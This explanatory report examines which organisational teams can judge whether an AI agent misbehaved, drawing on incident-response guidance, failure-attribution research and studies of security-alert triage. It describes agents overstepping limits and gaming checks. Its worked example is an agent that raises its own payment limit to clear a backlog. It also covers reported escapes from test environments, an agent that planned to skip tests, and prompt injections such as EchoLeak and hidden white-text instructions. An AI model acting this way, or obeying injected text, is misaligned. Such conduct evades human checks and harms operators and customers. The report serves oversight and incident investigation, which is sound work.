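# Who in an organisation is competent to judge whether an AI agent misbehaved

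## What has to be judged, and which teams might judge it

An AI agent is an AI model that uses tools, such as a web browser, a company database or a payment account, to pursue a goal with limited human direction. Its operator is the organisation or person that runs it and sets its task. Companies use agents to write software, research reports and buy goods. Occasionally an agent does something its operator did not expect, and somebody has to decide whether it misbehaved. That decision requires knowledge of the work the agent was doing, computer security and how AI models behave, and one team rarely has all three.

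### What an agent leaves behind

An agent includes both a model and the ordinary software around it, which engineers call scaffolding. The scaffolding assembles the text that the model receives, passes the model's requests to the tools and brings back the results. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) lists the records that such a system can keep: the developer's standing instructions, the user's request, any outside material that the agent read, its calls to tools, its written reasoning and the scaffolding's logs. The transcript is the record of a single run, including its messages, tool calls and sometimes the reasoning.

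Different records help identify different causes. An attacker's instruction will appear in the outside material, an ambiguous order in the user's request, and a lost error message perhaps only in the scaffolding's logs. The agent's written reasoning can help identify any of these causes. In one evaluation of an OpenAI agent, the reasoning explicitly included a plan to cheat by skipping the tests. But Ezell and colleagues caution that written reasoning does not always match the process that produced the action.

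The records also have gaps. If an agent works through a browser, its log may consist of snapshots, which may not show whether the user or the agent accepted a website's data policy in an earlier session. An investigator cannot rely on running the agent again to see what it did, because a model may give different outputs for the same input. For this reason, the *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025), from the industry's Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), advises operators to preserve the raw output. Logs also expire. In 2025 Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for thirty days by default, and for up to two years where it had detected a breach of its usage policies.

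### Why a surprise is not yet misconduct

Suppose a company runs an agent that matches suppliers' invoices to purchase orders and pays the ones that match. One morning it pays an invoice for which nobody can find an order. This could have happened in any of four ways, and the bank statement would look the same in each case. A manager may have told the agent last month to pay this supplier without an order. The invoice may have contained an instruction to pay, written in white text. The scaffolding may have given the agent an old order by mistake. Or the model may have paid without a matching order to clear its queue.

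Published examples can give just as little detail. CoSAI has a category for "rogue" agents that take unexpected actions, and illustrates it with an agent that closes a curtain when its user says a harmless "thanks". An attacker's hidden instruction and a model error would both produce this action, so the action alone doesn't show that the agent was "rogue". The six reports OpenAI disclosed in September 2026 concerned "unexpected or concerning" behaviour, in the words of ABC News' *OpenAI flags concerning new AI behavior* (2026), a description that doesn't separate surprising behaviour from worrying behaviour. *Exploring the AI Incident Documentation Practice* (Turri, 2026) lists the difficulty of tracing observable behaviour back to its causes among the main obstacles to understanding AI incidents.

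In May 2026, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and five partner agencies issued joint advice on adopting agents (CISA, 2026). As quoted in the newsletter TinyFish, it says organisations should assume that these systems "may behave unexpectedly" and plan accordingly. If unexpected behaviour is normal for agents, it cannot be the test of whether an agent misbehaved.

Security teams have long used a similar distinction. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025) defines an event as anything observable that involves computing assets, and an adverse event as one with a negative consequence, whatever the cause. It distinguishes both from an incident. According to the paper, telling an adverse event from an incident often takes further analysis. With agents, that analysis ends in a finding that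 the agent did or did not misbehave.

### The official definition of a control incident

*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), a set of ten voluntary practices from NIST, NSA and CISA, gives the most exact public account of what might be claimed in such a finding. NIST is the US standards institute and NSA is the National Security Agency. The guidance appeared in October. Over the summer, according to Johnson's *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (2026), OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and others had reported that models had escaped from test environments and hacked real organisations. The agencies write "super intelligence", or SI, which is now the government's preferred term for what most people call AI. The practices are mainly meant for developers and testers of highly capable agents,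 but the agencies add that they may also apply to organisations that deploy such agents.

The agencies define an "SI control incident" as an occurrence in which one or more agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise "explicit or implicit policies, controls, or security measures". A control is a rule or technical barrier that limits what an agent may do. The operator must have imposed these policies, controls or measures either to define the scope of the task or to ensure human oversight. The agencies call an event a near-miss if no such incident occurred but there was a foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

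The agencies set no threshold for *significant*. They say that severity may depend on the actions taken and the degree of impact on internal or external systems, but they leave severity scores to future work and ask organisations to establish their own criteria. They do make clear that no outside party need be affected. A press release from the NSA (2026) is worded more loosely, describing actions with "real-world impacts" outside the user's intent. An agent that switches off its own monitoring inside a sealed test network, and affects nothing else, could meet the definition in the guidance but arguably not the one in the press release. The guidance is the better text to work from, because an operator would want to know that an agent had escaped oversight even if it had done no damage.

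An incident's significance may also become clear late. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI did not discover or disclose two incidents it classed as "critical" until months afterwards. An operator that kept logs for only thirty days would by then have none left from the incident.

*Uninstructed* means that neither the operator nor an adversary directed the agent to take the action. If an operator orders something reckless and the agent does it, that is not a control incident. Cases that arise inside the organisation are harder to classify. Suppose an employee tells the invoice agent to bypass the company's approval step, and it does. The agent did what its user intended but broke company policy. Whether the action counts as instructed depends on whether that employee could speak for the operator, which is a fact about the company rather than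 the agent.

The last element, *compromising explicit or implicit policies or controls*, is easy to apply to explicit controls such as a spending limit or a list of permitted websites, but harder to apply to implicit ones. Suppose that any payment above $10,000 needs a second signature, and the agent settles an $18,000 invoice in two halves. No barrier failed and no written rule forbids two payments, but anyone who has worked in accounts would see at once that splitting the payment avoided the second signature. The agencies advise operators to give agents clear instructions on the scope and limits of a task. This leaves fewer rules implicit, but some will remain.

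Breaching a control counts as a control incident even if the control was flawed. One of the agencies' examples is an agent that exploits a weakness or misconfiguration introduced by human error. Other examples fall outside computer security, such as agents that move physical machinery without authority, contact outsiders or execute unauthorised financial transactions. The agencies explain that a system or its information is the target of a cybersecurity incident, whereas the AI system is the source of a control incident. An agent that breaks into another company's computers causes both. The split invoice could be a control incident without triggering any security alarms.

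### Why prompt injection falls outside it

In a prompt injection, an outsider plants instructions in material that an agent reads. The agencies treat the resulting actions as instructed, because an adversary directed them, and apply the same reasoning to a model in which someone has hidden a backdoor.

One example is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that researchers reported in 2025 and Microsoft fixed. An email with hidden instructions could lead Copilot to reveal confidential data without any action by the user, which no operator would want. Ezell and colleagues suggest that Copilot either failed to tell the hidden commands from trusted requests or recognised them and complied anyway. Either would be a weakness in the agent, but if an attacker had exploited it, the result would have been a cybersecurity incident, not a control incident.

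The two cases call for different work. After an attack, the operator looks for the attacker and closes the way in, but after an uninstructed action it has to ask whether the same model might do the same thing wherever else it runs. In *AI Incident Management*, Raunak and Cihon (2026) had drawn a similar distinction for NIST in May, between incidents where AI is the object, such as prompt injection, and incidents where it is the subject, such as reward hacking, in which a model scores well by a route that nobody intended.

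The distinction will not always be clear. The agencies say only that injected actions are not the "primary cause" of a control incident. If hidden text told an agent to forward one file, and the agent forwarded it and then deleted the log entry without being told to, an attacker would have started the run, but the deletion would still be the agent's own conduct.

### Three questions, and the knowledge each one needs

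The definition can be turned into three questions to put to any doubtful action:

1. Did the action go beyond what the task allowed?
2. Did it breach a control?
3. Did it come from the agent, rather than from the operator's instructions, an attacker or faulty surrounding software?

The agencies' definition combines task and controls, since some controls exist to define the task, but they are worth separating because an agent can fail on one and not the other. The invoice agent might pay the wrong supplier while respecting every limit on it, or use a colleague's password to pay the right one. The question about origin covers whether the action was "uninstructed" and also whether faulty software caused it, which the definition does not mention. Under a literal reading of the definition, an action caused by a bug in the scaffolding is uninstructed and could, strangely, count against the agent.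 Ezell and colleagues describe a coding agent that fails to correct a bug because it does not see all the error messages; if the scaffolding did not pass them on, the scaffolding is at fault.

An agent has misbehaved if the action was its own and either exceeded the task or breached a control. The more significant the case, the further up the organisation it should go.

Judging whether the task allowed an action requires domain knowledge, meaning knowledge of the work itself. The accounts clerk can judge this for the split invoice, but a security analyst probably cannot. Judging whether the agent breached a control requires security knowledge, including which permissions the agent held, what it could reach and what should have stopped it. Judging the action's origin depends most on machine-learning knowledge, because somebody has to read the transcript and decide whether a model would plausibly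 do this unprompted. It also requires a security specialist who can recognise an attack and someone in the business who remembers what the manager said last month.

The answers to these questions can differ within a single incident. In 2024 Buck Shlegeris described an agent with remote access to a user's computer that made unintended changes to the system and left the machine unusable. The agent had been granted its access, so connecting was not a breach. Whether the task allowed changes to the system depends on how the request was worded and what a competent administrator would have assumed. Reviewers would need to read the transcript to tell whether the problem began with the model or the tools.

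### Stopping, finding and assigning responsibility

"Dealing with" an agent involves three separate acts, though people tend to speak of it as one decision. Stopping the agent limits the damage, and whoever does it acts on the evidence at hand. The company would be right to suspend its invoice agent after a second odd payment, even if it later emerged that a manager had approved both. Making the finding takes longer because it requires the records and an answer to each of the three questions.

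Assigning responsibility concerns people and organisations. Even if an agent misbehaved in the full sense, the person who gave it unlimited access to the payment account may be responsible for the loss. After a prompt injection, the agent may be cleared, but somebody still has to explain why nothing filtered the incoming mail.

Resetting an agent's memory or rolling back its model in a rush to stop it may erase evidence an investigator needs. CoSAI therefore recommends making forensic copies before containment.

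Existing guidance divides some of this work. In CoSAI's sample table of roles, an incident commander is accountable for declaring an incident and taking the model offline, while an AI engineer is accountable for the technical investigation. The same framework puts business stakeholders on the response team, but the table has no column for them, so it gives nobody the job of saying what the task allowed. Nelson and colleagues make incident handlers responsible for verifying that an incident has occurred, and note that the organisation's leadership may make the decisions to shut down critical services.

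Responsibility is the least settled of the three. The Future Society (2026), a policy organisation, reported that accountability for AI incidents is fragmented across the companies that build, supply and use a system. In November, NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) still listed clarifying the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users as future work.

### The teams that might judge

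Five groups inside an organisation have some claim to judge whether an agent misbehaved. One is the business owner, the manager who answers for the agent's work, here perhaps the head of accounts. Nelson and colleagues expect business process owners to advise on priorities for response and recovery, which is a much smaller role than judging whether the conduct was wrong.

The security operations centre (SOC) watches the organisation's systems for attacks and responds to alerts. Some organisations hire an outside company to do this. The machine-learning team builds, adapts or configures the agent. It is the team most likely to understand a transcript, but it may be judging its own work.

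Model validators check models they did not build. Banks employ them, and regulators expect them to provide "effective challenge", meaning criticism by informed, objective people who can get a model changed. Internal audit examines whether other departments' controls work, and reports to the board.

The usual lists of whom to call tend to name the first three. Mayer Brown (2026), a law firm, includes AI engineers, information security and the relevant business unit among the groups to involve, and warns that undue reliance on cyber response capabilities "may backfire in some incidents". Its list omits model validators and internal auditors, as do the lists from CoSAI and from Nelson and colleagues, although the main job of both professions is judging other people's work.

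## What domain, security and machine-learning knowledge each reveal

In this invented case, an insurer runs an agent that checks home-contents claims against customers' policies and submits the valid ones for payment. The payment system pays claims of up to $500 immediately and holds larger ones for a human handler. After a storm, the held claims pile up, and the claims department tells the agent to clear the backlog. The agent's account can edit the payment settings because the engineer who installed the agent needed that permission for a test and never removed it. The agent raises the limit for immediate payment from $500 to $5,000 and pays 40 claims before anyone notices.

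### Three people look at the same forty payments

The claims manager opens the 40 files and finds that 37 of the claims are good. The other three should have gone to a loss adjuster, who inspects damage in person, because the customers had bought their policies only days before the storm. The manager also knows that the limit exists because the insurer wants a person to check claims above $500 for signs of fraud before it pays. "Clear the backlog" meant getting the held claims ready for the handlers, so the manager concludes that the agent went beyond its task. But the claim files don't show who raised the limit, and the manager may well assume that somebody in IT did. If all 40 claims had been good, the manager might not have complained.

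The security analyst's access log shows one change to a setting and then 40 payments, all made by a valid account within its permissions. Nobody stole a password, and no alert went off. After a closer look, the analyst notices that an account that pays claims should never be able to set its own limit, removes the permission and records a configuration error. But the log doesn't show why the insurer set the limit at $500, or whether the agent found the setting by itself or followed an order.

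The machine-learning engineer reads the transcript. After the payment system held the first large claim, the agent listed its tools, found the one for payment settings and wrote that a higher limit would let it finish. The engineer finds no instruction to raise the limit in the messages or the claim documents, and concludes that the idea came from the model, which might do the same in other departments that use it. But the engineer can't tell whether the change mattered, without knowing whether insurers raise such limits after every storm.

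Together, these accounts answer the questions about task, control and origin, and support a finding that the agent misbehaved. On their own, the manager would have only three doubtful claims and the analyst only a permission to remove. *Detecting AI Agent Failures Is Not Enough to Govern Them* (Singh, 2026) describes a similar division when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A researcher reading a transcript could see odd model behaviour where a security system registered suspicious use of credentials.

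### Changing one fact at a time

Suppose one customer's repair estimate contained a line in white text telling the agent that the limit for storm claims was now $5,000 and that it should update the setting. The payments and the access log would be the same, but this would be a prompt injection, which clears the agent of misbehaviour. The claims manager has the same estimate on file but would see a blank margin where the line is. Only somebody who examines everything the agent read would discover the injection.

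Now suppose there was no hidden text, but the department had an unwritten exception. For two weeks after a storm, handlers have always raised the limit to $5,000 themselves and paid without a second review. The agent did what an experienced handler would have done, so it neither exceeded the task nor breached a control. The analyst and the engineer could still misjudge it after studying their records closely, because only people in the claims department know about the exception.

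Whoever asks the manager about the custom has to ask precisely. If handlers could pay larger sums but only a supervisor could change the setting, the payments were fine but the change was a breach. If the agent had no information about the custom, it broke no rule, but the engineer should still worry because the agent would presumably have done the same in a week without a storm.

In the last version, the fault is in the scaffolding. Insurers record a "reserve" for each claim, an estimate of what it will cost. Suppose the model sent a request to record a reserve of $5,000, and the scaffolding wrote that figure into the payment limit instead. The agent went on submitting valid claims, as it was supposed to, but the payment system stopped holding the large ones. An analyst who had only the access log would see that the agent's account had changed the limit, and would blame the agent. An engineer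 who compared the model's request with the command that reached the payment system could find the fault in minutes.

### What people who know the work can see

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of what a domain expert adds. The researchers gave the central question of each of two unpublished machine-learning papers to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 of model use and access to computing hardware. The papers' original authors, who had spent months on the same questions, then graded the results as they would a conference submission. They gave one a 2 out of 6 and the other a 1, and were confident or certain of their assessments. The agents had done all the engineering without human help, so a reviewer who checked only whether the experiments ran would have found little wrong.

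The agents also had AI reviewers, which raised many of the same objections but mostly returned a "weak reject". According to Kirgis and colleagues, the human and AI reviews differed largely in which problems they prioritised. The human experts thought the hand-picked and synthetic data was the most damning problem, whereas the AI reviews listed it among many minor concerns. Similarly, a reviewer at the insurer with no experience of claims might list the missing inspections alongside a few misspelt names.

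This evidence concerns the quality of work, not misconduct. It also comes from only two papers, and the graders knew they were reading an AI's work. Kirgis and colleagues found no significant cheating, but in the logs they found that one agent had saved an access token, a credential that works much like a password, in its code repository. An expert who graded only the finished paper would have had no reason to look there.

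In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked a larger group of 36 people to complete six short programming tasks each with a coding agent. In two of the six, the agent's code contained a planted defect that the automatic checks didn't catch. Participants fixed the defect in 28 of the 71 attempts with usable results. In the other 43 they handed over faulty code, and in 34 of those they rated their confidence that it met the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5.

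In one study, beginners fixed 17% of the hidden defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. The study had only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, and success varied from 8% on one task to 75% on another, so the percentages are rough. But the result still counts against the assumption that the people who use agents most are best placed to check them.

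In one task, the agent had to write code that added up a customer's charges, and the planted defect made the code ignore refunds. Entering a charge and an equal refund would reveal the defect, because the balance should then be zero, but rerunning the supplied example would not. Across all the tasks, participants did some checking of their own in 65 of the 71 attempts. They produced evidence that could expose the defect in only 35 attempts, and in five of those they failed to see what it meant. A security analyst could likewise check the policy number on all 40 insurance claims and never ask when each customer had bought the policy.

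Past success may also make people less careful. Participants fixed a hidden defect in 12 of 24 attempts when it came straight after a task the agent had visibly failed, but in only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second group had only six people, so Dissanayake and colleagues treat the result as suggestive. If it holds, a claims manager who has watched an agent pay thousands of claims correctly is less likely to notice the first one it gets wrong.

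Experienced developers take shortcuts as well. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 of them in July and August 2025, including 12 from the researchers' own company, Microsoft. When reviewing an agent's finished work, many treated its plan as a faithful account of what it had done and passing tests as proof that the code was correct. They also skimmed, and they tended to trust the agent where they lacked knowledge themselves. One had shipped a feature in Go, a programming language that had been new to them a month earlier, and said, "I'm not a judge of Go, but it works." The organisation arguably had no domain expert reviewing that feature.

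### What permissions can and can't explain

The same interviews suggest that people who know the work may know little about what the agent can access. One developer said another team had set up the agent and probably chosen its model. Another used the default settings and had "not messed around with the configurations too much". A third kept a list of things the agent must never delete. Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed software developers, who are more likely than most to understand such settings. A claims manager would probably know less, so somebody with security knowledge has to establish what the agent's account could do.

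Knowing what an agent's account could do may not settle whether the agent misbehaved, as a dispute at Amazon shows. In December 2025 a system at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, was interrupted for 13 hours. Four people familiar with the matter told the Financial Times, according to GeekWire, that engineers had let Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, make changes, and that Kiro had decided to "delete and recreate the environment". Amazon blamed "user error", specifically a role with misconfigured access, and said the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a manual action. It added that the event affected one service, which customers use to track their spending, in one of 39 regions.

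By contrast, an AI-generated entry in the OECD's incident monitor, *Amazon AWS Outages Linked to Autonomous AI Coding Tool* (2026), treats the outage as a malfunction of an AI system and calls Kiro's changes unauthorised. The Financial Times and Amazon even disagreed about the number of incidents. The newspaper reported a second one, but Amazon called that claim "entirely false". An Amazon spokesperson later told GeekWire that the second incident had happened elsewhere in Amazon, not at AWS.

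The two explanations of the December outage are compatible. An overly broad role explains why Kiro was able to delete the environment, but not why it did. Amazon is right that a person with the same role could have done the same damage, but that person would have had to explain the decision. A misconfigured control also doesn't rule out misbehaviour under the US agencies' definition.

It is unclear whether the task allowed the deletion, because neither Amazon's statement nor GeekWire's account gives the wording of the request. Rebuilding an environment can be an ordinary way to repair it, and if the engineers had asked for a repair by any available means, Kiro may have done as it was told. Without the wording, the finding of "user error" covers the access controls and who was responsible for them, but not whether Kiro misbehaved.

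Systems also usually check permissions one action at a time. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how, when a model can work alone for long periods, each step can look acceptable although nobody would have approved the sequence. OpenAI concluded that reviewers should also ask what outcome the sequence is working towards. At the insurer, the account was allowed both to edit a setting and to pay a claim. Only somebody who considered the two actions together, and knew what the limit was for, would see that the agent had removed a human check.

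### Finding the step where a run went wrong

The engineer traces an outcome back to a particular action in the transcript. Researchers call this failure attribution, and *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) defines it exactly. An agent's mistake at a given step is decisive if replacing that action with a correct one, and letting the later steps adjust, would turn the failed run into a successful one. If several mistakes qualify, the earliest one counts.

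At the insurer, the decisive step is the change to the limit, because the 40 improper payments would not have happened if the agent had messaged the handlers instead. But the definition covers only agents' actions during the run. It excludes the engineer, who left the permission open months earlier and does not appear in the transcript. An investigator who relies on this method alone will therefore always blame an agent.

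Finding what caused a failure is slow even for specialists. Zhang and colleagues had three experts label the agent and step responsible for each of 184 failed runs by multi-agent systems. The experts spent a total of 84 hours, and each was unsure about 15% to 30% of their own labels. When AI models did the same task, the best method for naming the responsible agent was right 53.5% of the time, and the best result for the exact step was 14.2%.

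Those figures are now out of date. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested five newer commercial models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, on the same collection of runs. The models found the right step in 43% to 52% of the short transcripts (nine steps on average) and 25% to 39% of the longer ones (29 steps on average). Purpose-built methods score in a similar range. *FALAT* (2026) reports 46% on the short transcripts and 29% on the long ones, and *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports 50% overall.

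The insurer's agent works alone, which should make its failures easier to attribute. *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) left single-agent runs out of its tests on a newer benchmark, Who&When Pro, on the grounds that attribution there is nearly solved. But high scores on that benchmark should be read with caution, because they don't require any diagnosis. Its makers create each failure by adding an extra instruction to the agent's prompt at one step. In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) report that a simple classifier reading each step of the agent's reasoning in isolation picked out the faulty one in 95% to 100% of runs in two of the systems the benchmark covers.

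Such scores are also limited as evidence of competence, because the researchers caused each error in these tests by inserting an instruction. A judge that names the right step has found where the run went wrong, but has not discovered that somebody told the agent to do it. In a real investigation, finding such an instruction could clear the agent.

Human experts also disagree about where runs go wrong. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which three specialists, each with at least five years' experience in AI, marked the faulty steps in 289 transcripts. Of the steps that anyone marked, all three agreed on 16%, and 56% were marked by only one specialist. The paper concludes that many failures have no single correct attribution, and that earlier tests were unfair to AI models because they assumed one.

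In the main example, one analyst expects an agent to search the web first, while another is happy for it to start by writing code. They disagree about how to do the work, and knowing more about language models wouldn't resolve that. An engineer tracing a failure through a claims transcript would face similar choices, and would need the claims manager to say which steps were normal.

### How far to trust the agent's own explanation

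The written reasoning in a transcript is the most tempting evidence of cause because it reads like an explanation. AI judges rely heavily on it. Xu and Gao gave three commercial models 311 runs of an agent that plays text games, with one error planted in each run. The models found the faulty step in 56% to 59% of runs when the agent's reasoning was included, but in only 11% to 15% without it.

This matters more because the reasoning isn't always a true record of how the model reached its action, as Ezell and colleagues cautioned. One developer whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed estimated that about 10% of explanations were wrong, and added that the agent sounds very confident when it is wrong. That figure is one person's impression. Most interviewees never made a point of reading the reasoning while an agent worked.

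Zheng and colleagues found a different gap, in which a model's written answer leaves out information that the model has. They trained a simple classifier on the internal activity of small open models as they read failed runs. For one of them, Qwen 7B, the classifier located the faulty step in 48% of short transcripts, while the best of three ways of asking the model directly located it in 14%. The models were judging other agents' work, so the experiment doesn't show that an agent misreports its own motives.

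Suppose the insurer's agent had written "storm claims have a higher limit" just before changing the setting. It might have read this in an old case note, or it might have made it up. The engineer can search everything the agent read for a source. If a note looks like the source, the engineer can restore the system to the moment before the change, remove the note and run the agent again, perhaps 20 times, since its behaviour varies. If the agent still raises the limit in most of the runs, the note probably wasn't the cause. This takes far more effort than reading the transcript and requires a safe copy of the payment system and the same version of the model.

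If an agent writes that it will raise the limit to avoid the human handlers and then does so, the reasoning and the action support each other. Innocent-sounding reasoning is weaker evidence, because an agent could produce it whatever caused its behaviour.

### Persistence, and the word "rogue"

People who agree on what happened may still disagree about how to describe it. One mild description of the insurer's case is that the agent had no bad intention and was only trying to finish its job, but carried on past the point where an employee would have stopped to ask. OpenAI has said that persistence helps long-running models solve hard problems but also gives them more opportunities to take unwanted actions.

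That explanation may well be right, and it is useful to the engineer, who might respond with clearer instructions about when to stop. But it doesn't change the finding, because none of the three questions is about motive, and an agent that removes a human check out of diligence has still removed it. OpenAI treated it as a safety problem when a long-running model behaved unexpectedly during internal use. The company paused access, built new tests from the failures and added monitoring of whole runs before restoring limited access.

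Singh objects to saying that agents have "gone rogue", arguing that the phrase treats their autonomy as the cause and obscures the company's responsibility for the conditions that made the action possible. In their report, Singh and Samir Passi, who also worked on the developer interviews, call an agent's freedom to choose how to do its task "delegated discretion". Because the company delegates this discretion, it remains responsible for keeping the agent within limits, even if nobody could have predicted exactly what the agent would do.

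The best reply is that an account of only the company's failures would omit something other people need to know. OpenAI called the Hugging Face breach evidence that capable agents can now work around technical controls when safeguards are inadequate. If that is true of a model, it is true wherever the model runs, including at companies whose own settings are in order. Blaming "user error" by the people who set up the controls can also suit a company because it protects the product, much as blaming a "rogue agent" might protect management. GeekWire points out that Amazon sells AI coding agents to its customers, which makes any story about outages caused by AI especially unwelcome.

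Singh could answer that developers train their models to persist, so they are also responsible for the models' habits. That seems right, and it is a reason to make the finding about the agent carefully, because a developer can't correct a habit nobody has identified. The insurer may decide that the engineer who left the permission open, or whoever should have checked the installation, was responsible for the 40 payments. But if its travel-claims department runs the same model with different permissions, somebody there still needs to know that the agent looked for a way around the limit.

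## How security operations centres judge alerts

Of the groups that might judge an agent, the security operations centre (SOC) has the most practice at quickly deciding whether something odd is harmful. Its analysts do this all day, often for systems that other people built and other departments use. Researchers have interviewed these analysts, tested them and taken jobs alongside them, so there is decent evidence about how well people judge events they only partly understand.

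### From alert to closed ticket

Suppose that, after the 40 payments, the insurer wants to know whenever anyone changes a payment limit. An analyst writes a rule for this into the SIEM (security information and event management system), which collects logs from across the organisation and raises an alert when they match a rule. People therefore make the first decision about an alert before it appears, when they choose what the software should look for. Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022), in *99% False Positives*, surveyed 20 security practitioners and interviewed 21 in seven SOCs. They found that analysts also choose which logs to collect, and adjust the rules when too many harmless events match them.

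When the limit next changes, the alert goes to a first-tier analyst. *Matched and Mismatched SOCs* (Kokulu, Soneji and colleagues, 2019) describes the usual tiers. The first tier monitors alerts as they arrive, and the second investigates the difficult ones. Large organisations may have a third tier, which looks for hidden threats and tests the defences. Some SOCs have no tiers and expect every analyst to handle a case from start to finish.

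First-tier analysts triage alerts, deciding which to dismiss, investigate or escalate. They use the alert itself, the log entries around it and perhaps a database of each machine's purpose and owner. They have little time. *Supporting intrusion detection work practice* (Goodall, Lutters and Komlodi, 2009) quotes an analyst who needed only "two seconds" to dismiss a familiar kind of false positive. An analyst at the insurer would see a valid account making a change that its permissions allow, and might dismiss the alert just as fast.

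First-tier analysts are supposed to escalate a case when it exceeds their skills or responsibilities, but they also escalate cases because they lack the access to investigate them. *Humans Are Dynamic — Our Tools Should Be Too* (Sundaramurthy, Wesch and colleagues, 2017) describes a typical analyst who hears "no access" whenever he tries to check something, and who learns to pass on anything that needs real investigation.

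Escalation can also fail because the recipient does not act. In 2013 a detection tool at the American retailer Target found malware installed to steal customers' card data. The company's SOC in Bangalore escalated the alert to the one in Minneapolis, which took no action. Alahmadi and colleagues suggest that the security team may have been sceptical of the tool, while Kokulu and colleagues say the reasons are unknown.

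A second-tier analyst reads the first analyst's report, gathers more records and works out which systems are affected. This analyst can often also block an activity or deactivate an account. One manager told Kokulu and colleagues that the SOC had 30 minutes to contain the most urgent incidents, an hour for the next level, two hours for the one after, and 24 or 48 hours for the rest. It met these targets 87% of the time, and the manager wanted it to be faster. Half an hour is enough to suspend the insurer's agent, but probably not to find the engineer who can read its transcript and the claims manager who knows what the limit is for.

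Finally, somebody closes the ticket, usually an analyst if the SOC is in-house. The analyst may also adjust the rule so that similar events don't raise an alert again. An outsourced SOC may only be able to notify its customer, who decides what to do. A closed ticket means only that the SOC has no more work to do on the alert. It doesn't establish whether an agent misbehaved, though a manager reading a monthly report could easily assume that it does.

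### Knowing what is normal here

Analysts need technical knowledge that would be useful in any security operations centre, and knowledge of the particular place where they work. Goodall, Lutters and Komlodi (2004), in *I know my network*, called these common and situated expertise, and found that analysts collaborate far more than people had assumed. For their longer 2009 account, they interviewed 11 people who monitored networks for intrusions, met two groups of six, read a year's messages on a specialist mailing list and surveyed 54 more analysts.

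Goodall and colleagues found that an activity that is normal on one network may signal an intrusion on another. "I can tell if something's going on, I know the network," one analyst said. In the simplest case, an attack on Windows software is harmless if the target runs Linux, but somebody has to know that it does. The analysts kept most of this knowledge in their heads. The researchers warn that memory becomes inadequate as a network grows and more people share the work of running it.

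Analysts also need to know the business. One analyst Alahmadi and colleagues interviewed had investigated a large flow of data from a customer to another company before discovering that the customer had just bought that company. Another noticed that a customer had no traffic on a Friday, which turned out to be because of local working hours. A third saw a lot of unfamiliar network traffic and asked the networking team at the next desk, who didn't know what it was either. It came from a new security tool that somebody had installed without telling the SOC.

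Some gaps in an analyst's information are harder to fill. An analyst may lack the security clearance to see a customer's network diagram, and an outsourced SOC sees only the logs its contract provides for. In interviews by Kokulu and colleagues, 71% of analysts and 60% of managers reported poor visibility of devices and networks, the most common complaint. One participant's university expected each student to bring at least four devices to every class, which made a complete list of machines impossible.

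SOCs can therefore judge matters outside their own expertise when they can reach someone who knows the area involved. For the insurer's agent, that person is the claims manager, but a SOC would not normally think to call the claims manager about a changed setting.

### Two kinds of false positive

A lead analyst told Alahmadi and colleagues, "We know 99% of the alarms we generate are false positives." This is one person's estimate, though it gave their paper its title. In their survey, one respondent said that one in every 100 alerts investigated was a real threat, and another said that 50 in every 200 were legitimate.

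The interviews also showed that "false positive" covers two things. In a false alarm, nothing relevant to security has happened. One SOC had a customer that sold a piece of furniture called a drop table, and every sale set off an alert because "drop table" is also a command for deleting data from a database. In a benign trigger, the rule works as intended, but the organisation has a legitimate reason for the activity. For example, rules that detect outdated versions of Java produce many correct alerts about old software that companies have chosen to keep. According to one incident responder, most alerts are benign triggers.

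This distinction may explain why two studies seem to contradict each other. Fifteen of the 18 people Kokulu and colleagues interviewed said false positives were not a major problem, but 14 of the 20 in the later survey agreed that their tools produced them frequently. Someone who regards a benign trigger as the tool working correctly can hold both views.

Most harmless alerts about agents will probably be benign triggers. The insurer's new rule will correctly detect every change to the payment limit, including those that the claims department makes after each storm under its unwritten exception. A better detector wouldn't reduce these alerts, because the detections are already correct, so somebody has to tell the SOC about the exception.

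For *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2024) collected 115 million alerts over four years, or nearly 80,000 a day, from the security operations centre that protects an American supercomputing centre with more than 17,000 users. In a set of slides, Yang (2024) counts 227 reports of true attacks there between 2002 and 2022. The periods differ, so the two figures don't give a rate, but real attacks were clearly very rare among the alerts.

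### Why a good monitor produces mostly harmless alerts

The same thing happens with agents, even if the monitor is good. Suppose a company's agents complete 10,000 runs a day and misbehave in 10 of them. An automatic monitor checks every run and flags 95% of the bad runs and only 2% of the others.

The monitor flags 9.5 bad runs on an average day (95% of 10) and about 200 ordinary ones (2% of 9,990). The SOC therefore receives about 209 alerts, of which 4.5% are real. Most alerts are false because there are 999 ordinary runs for every bad one, even though the monitor wrongly flags only one ordinary run in 50. The table shows what happens if the company changes one thing at a time.

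| Change | Alerts a day | Share that are real | Bad runs missed a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 209 | 4.5% | 0.5 |
| The monitor catches every bad run | 210 | 4.8% | 0 |
| It flags 1% of ordinary runs | 109 | 8.7% | 0.5 |
| It flags 0.1% of ordinary runs | 19 | 49% | 0.5 |
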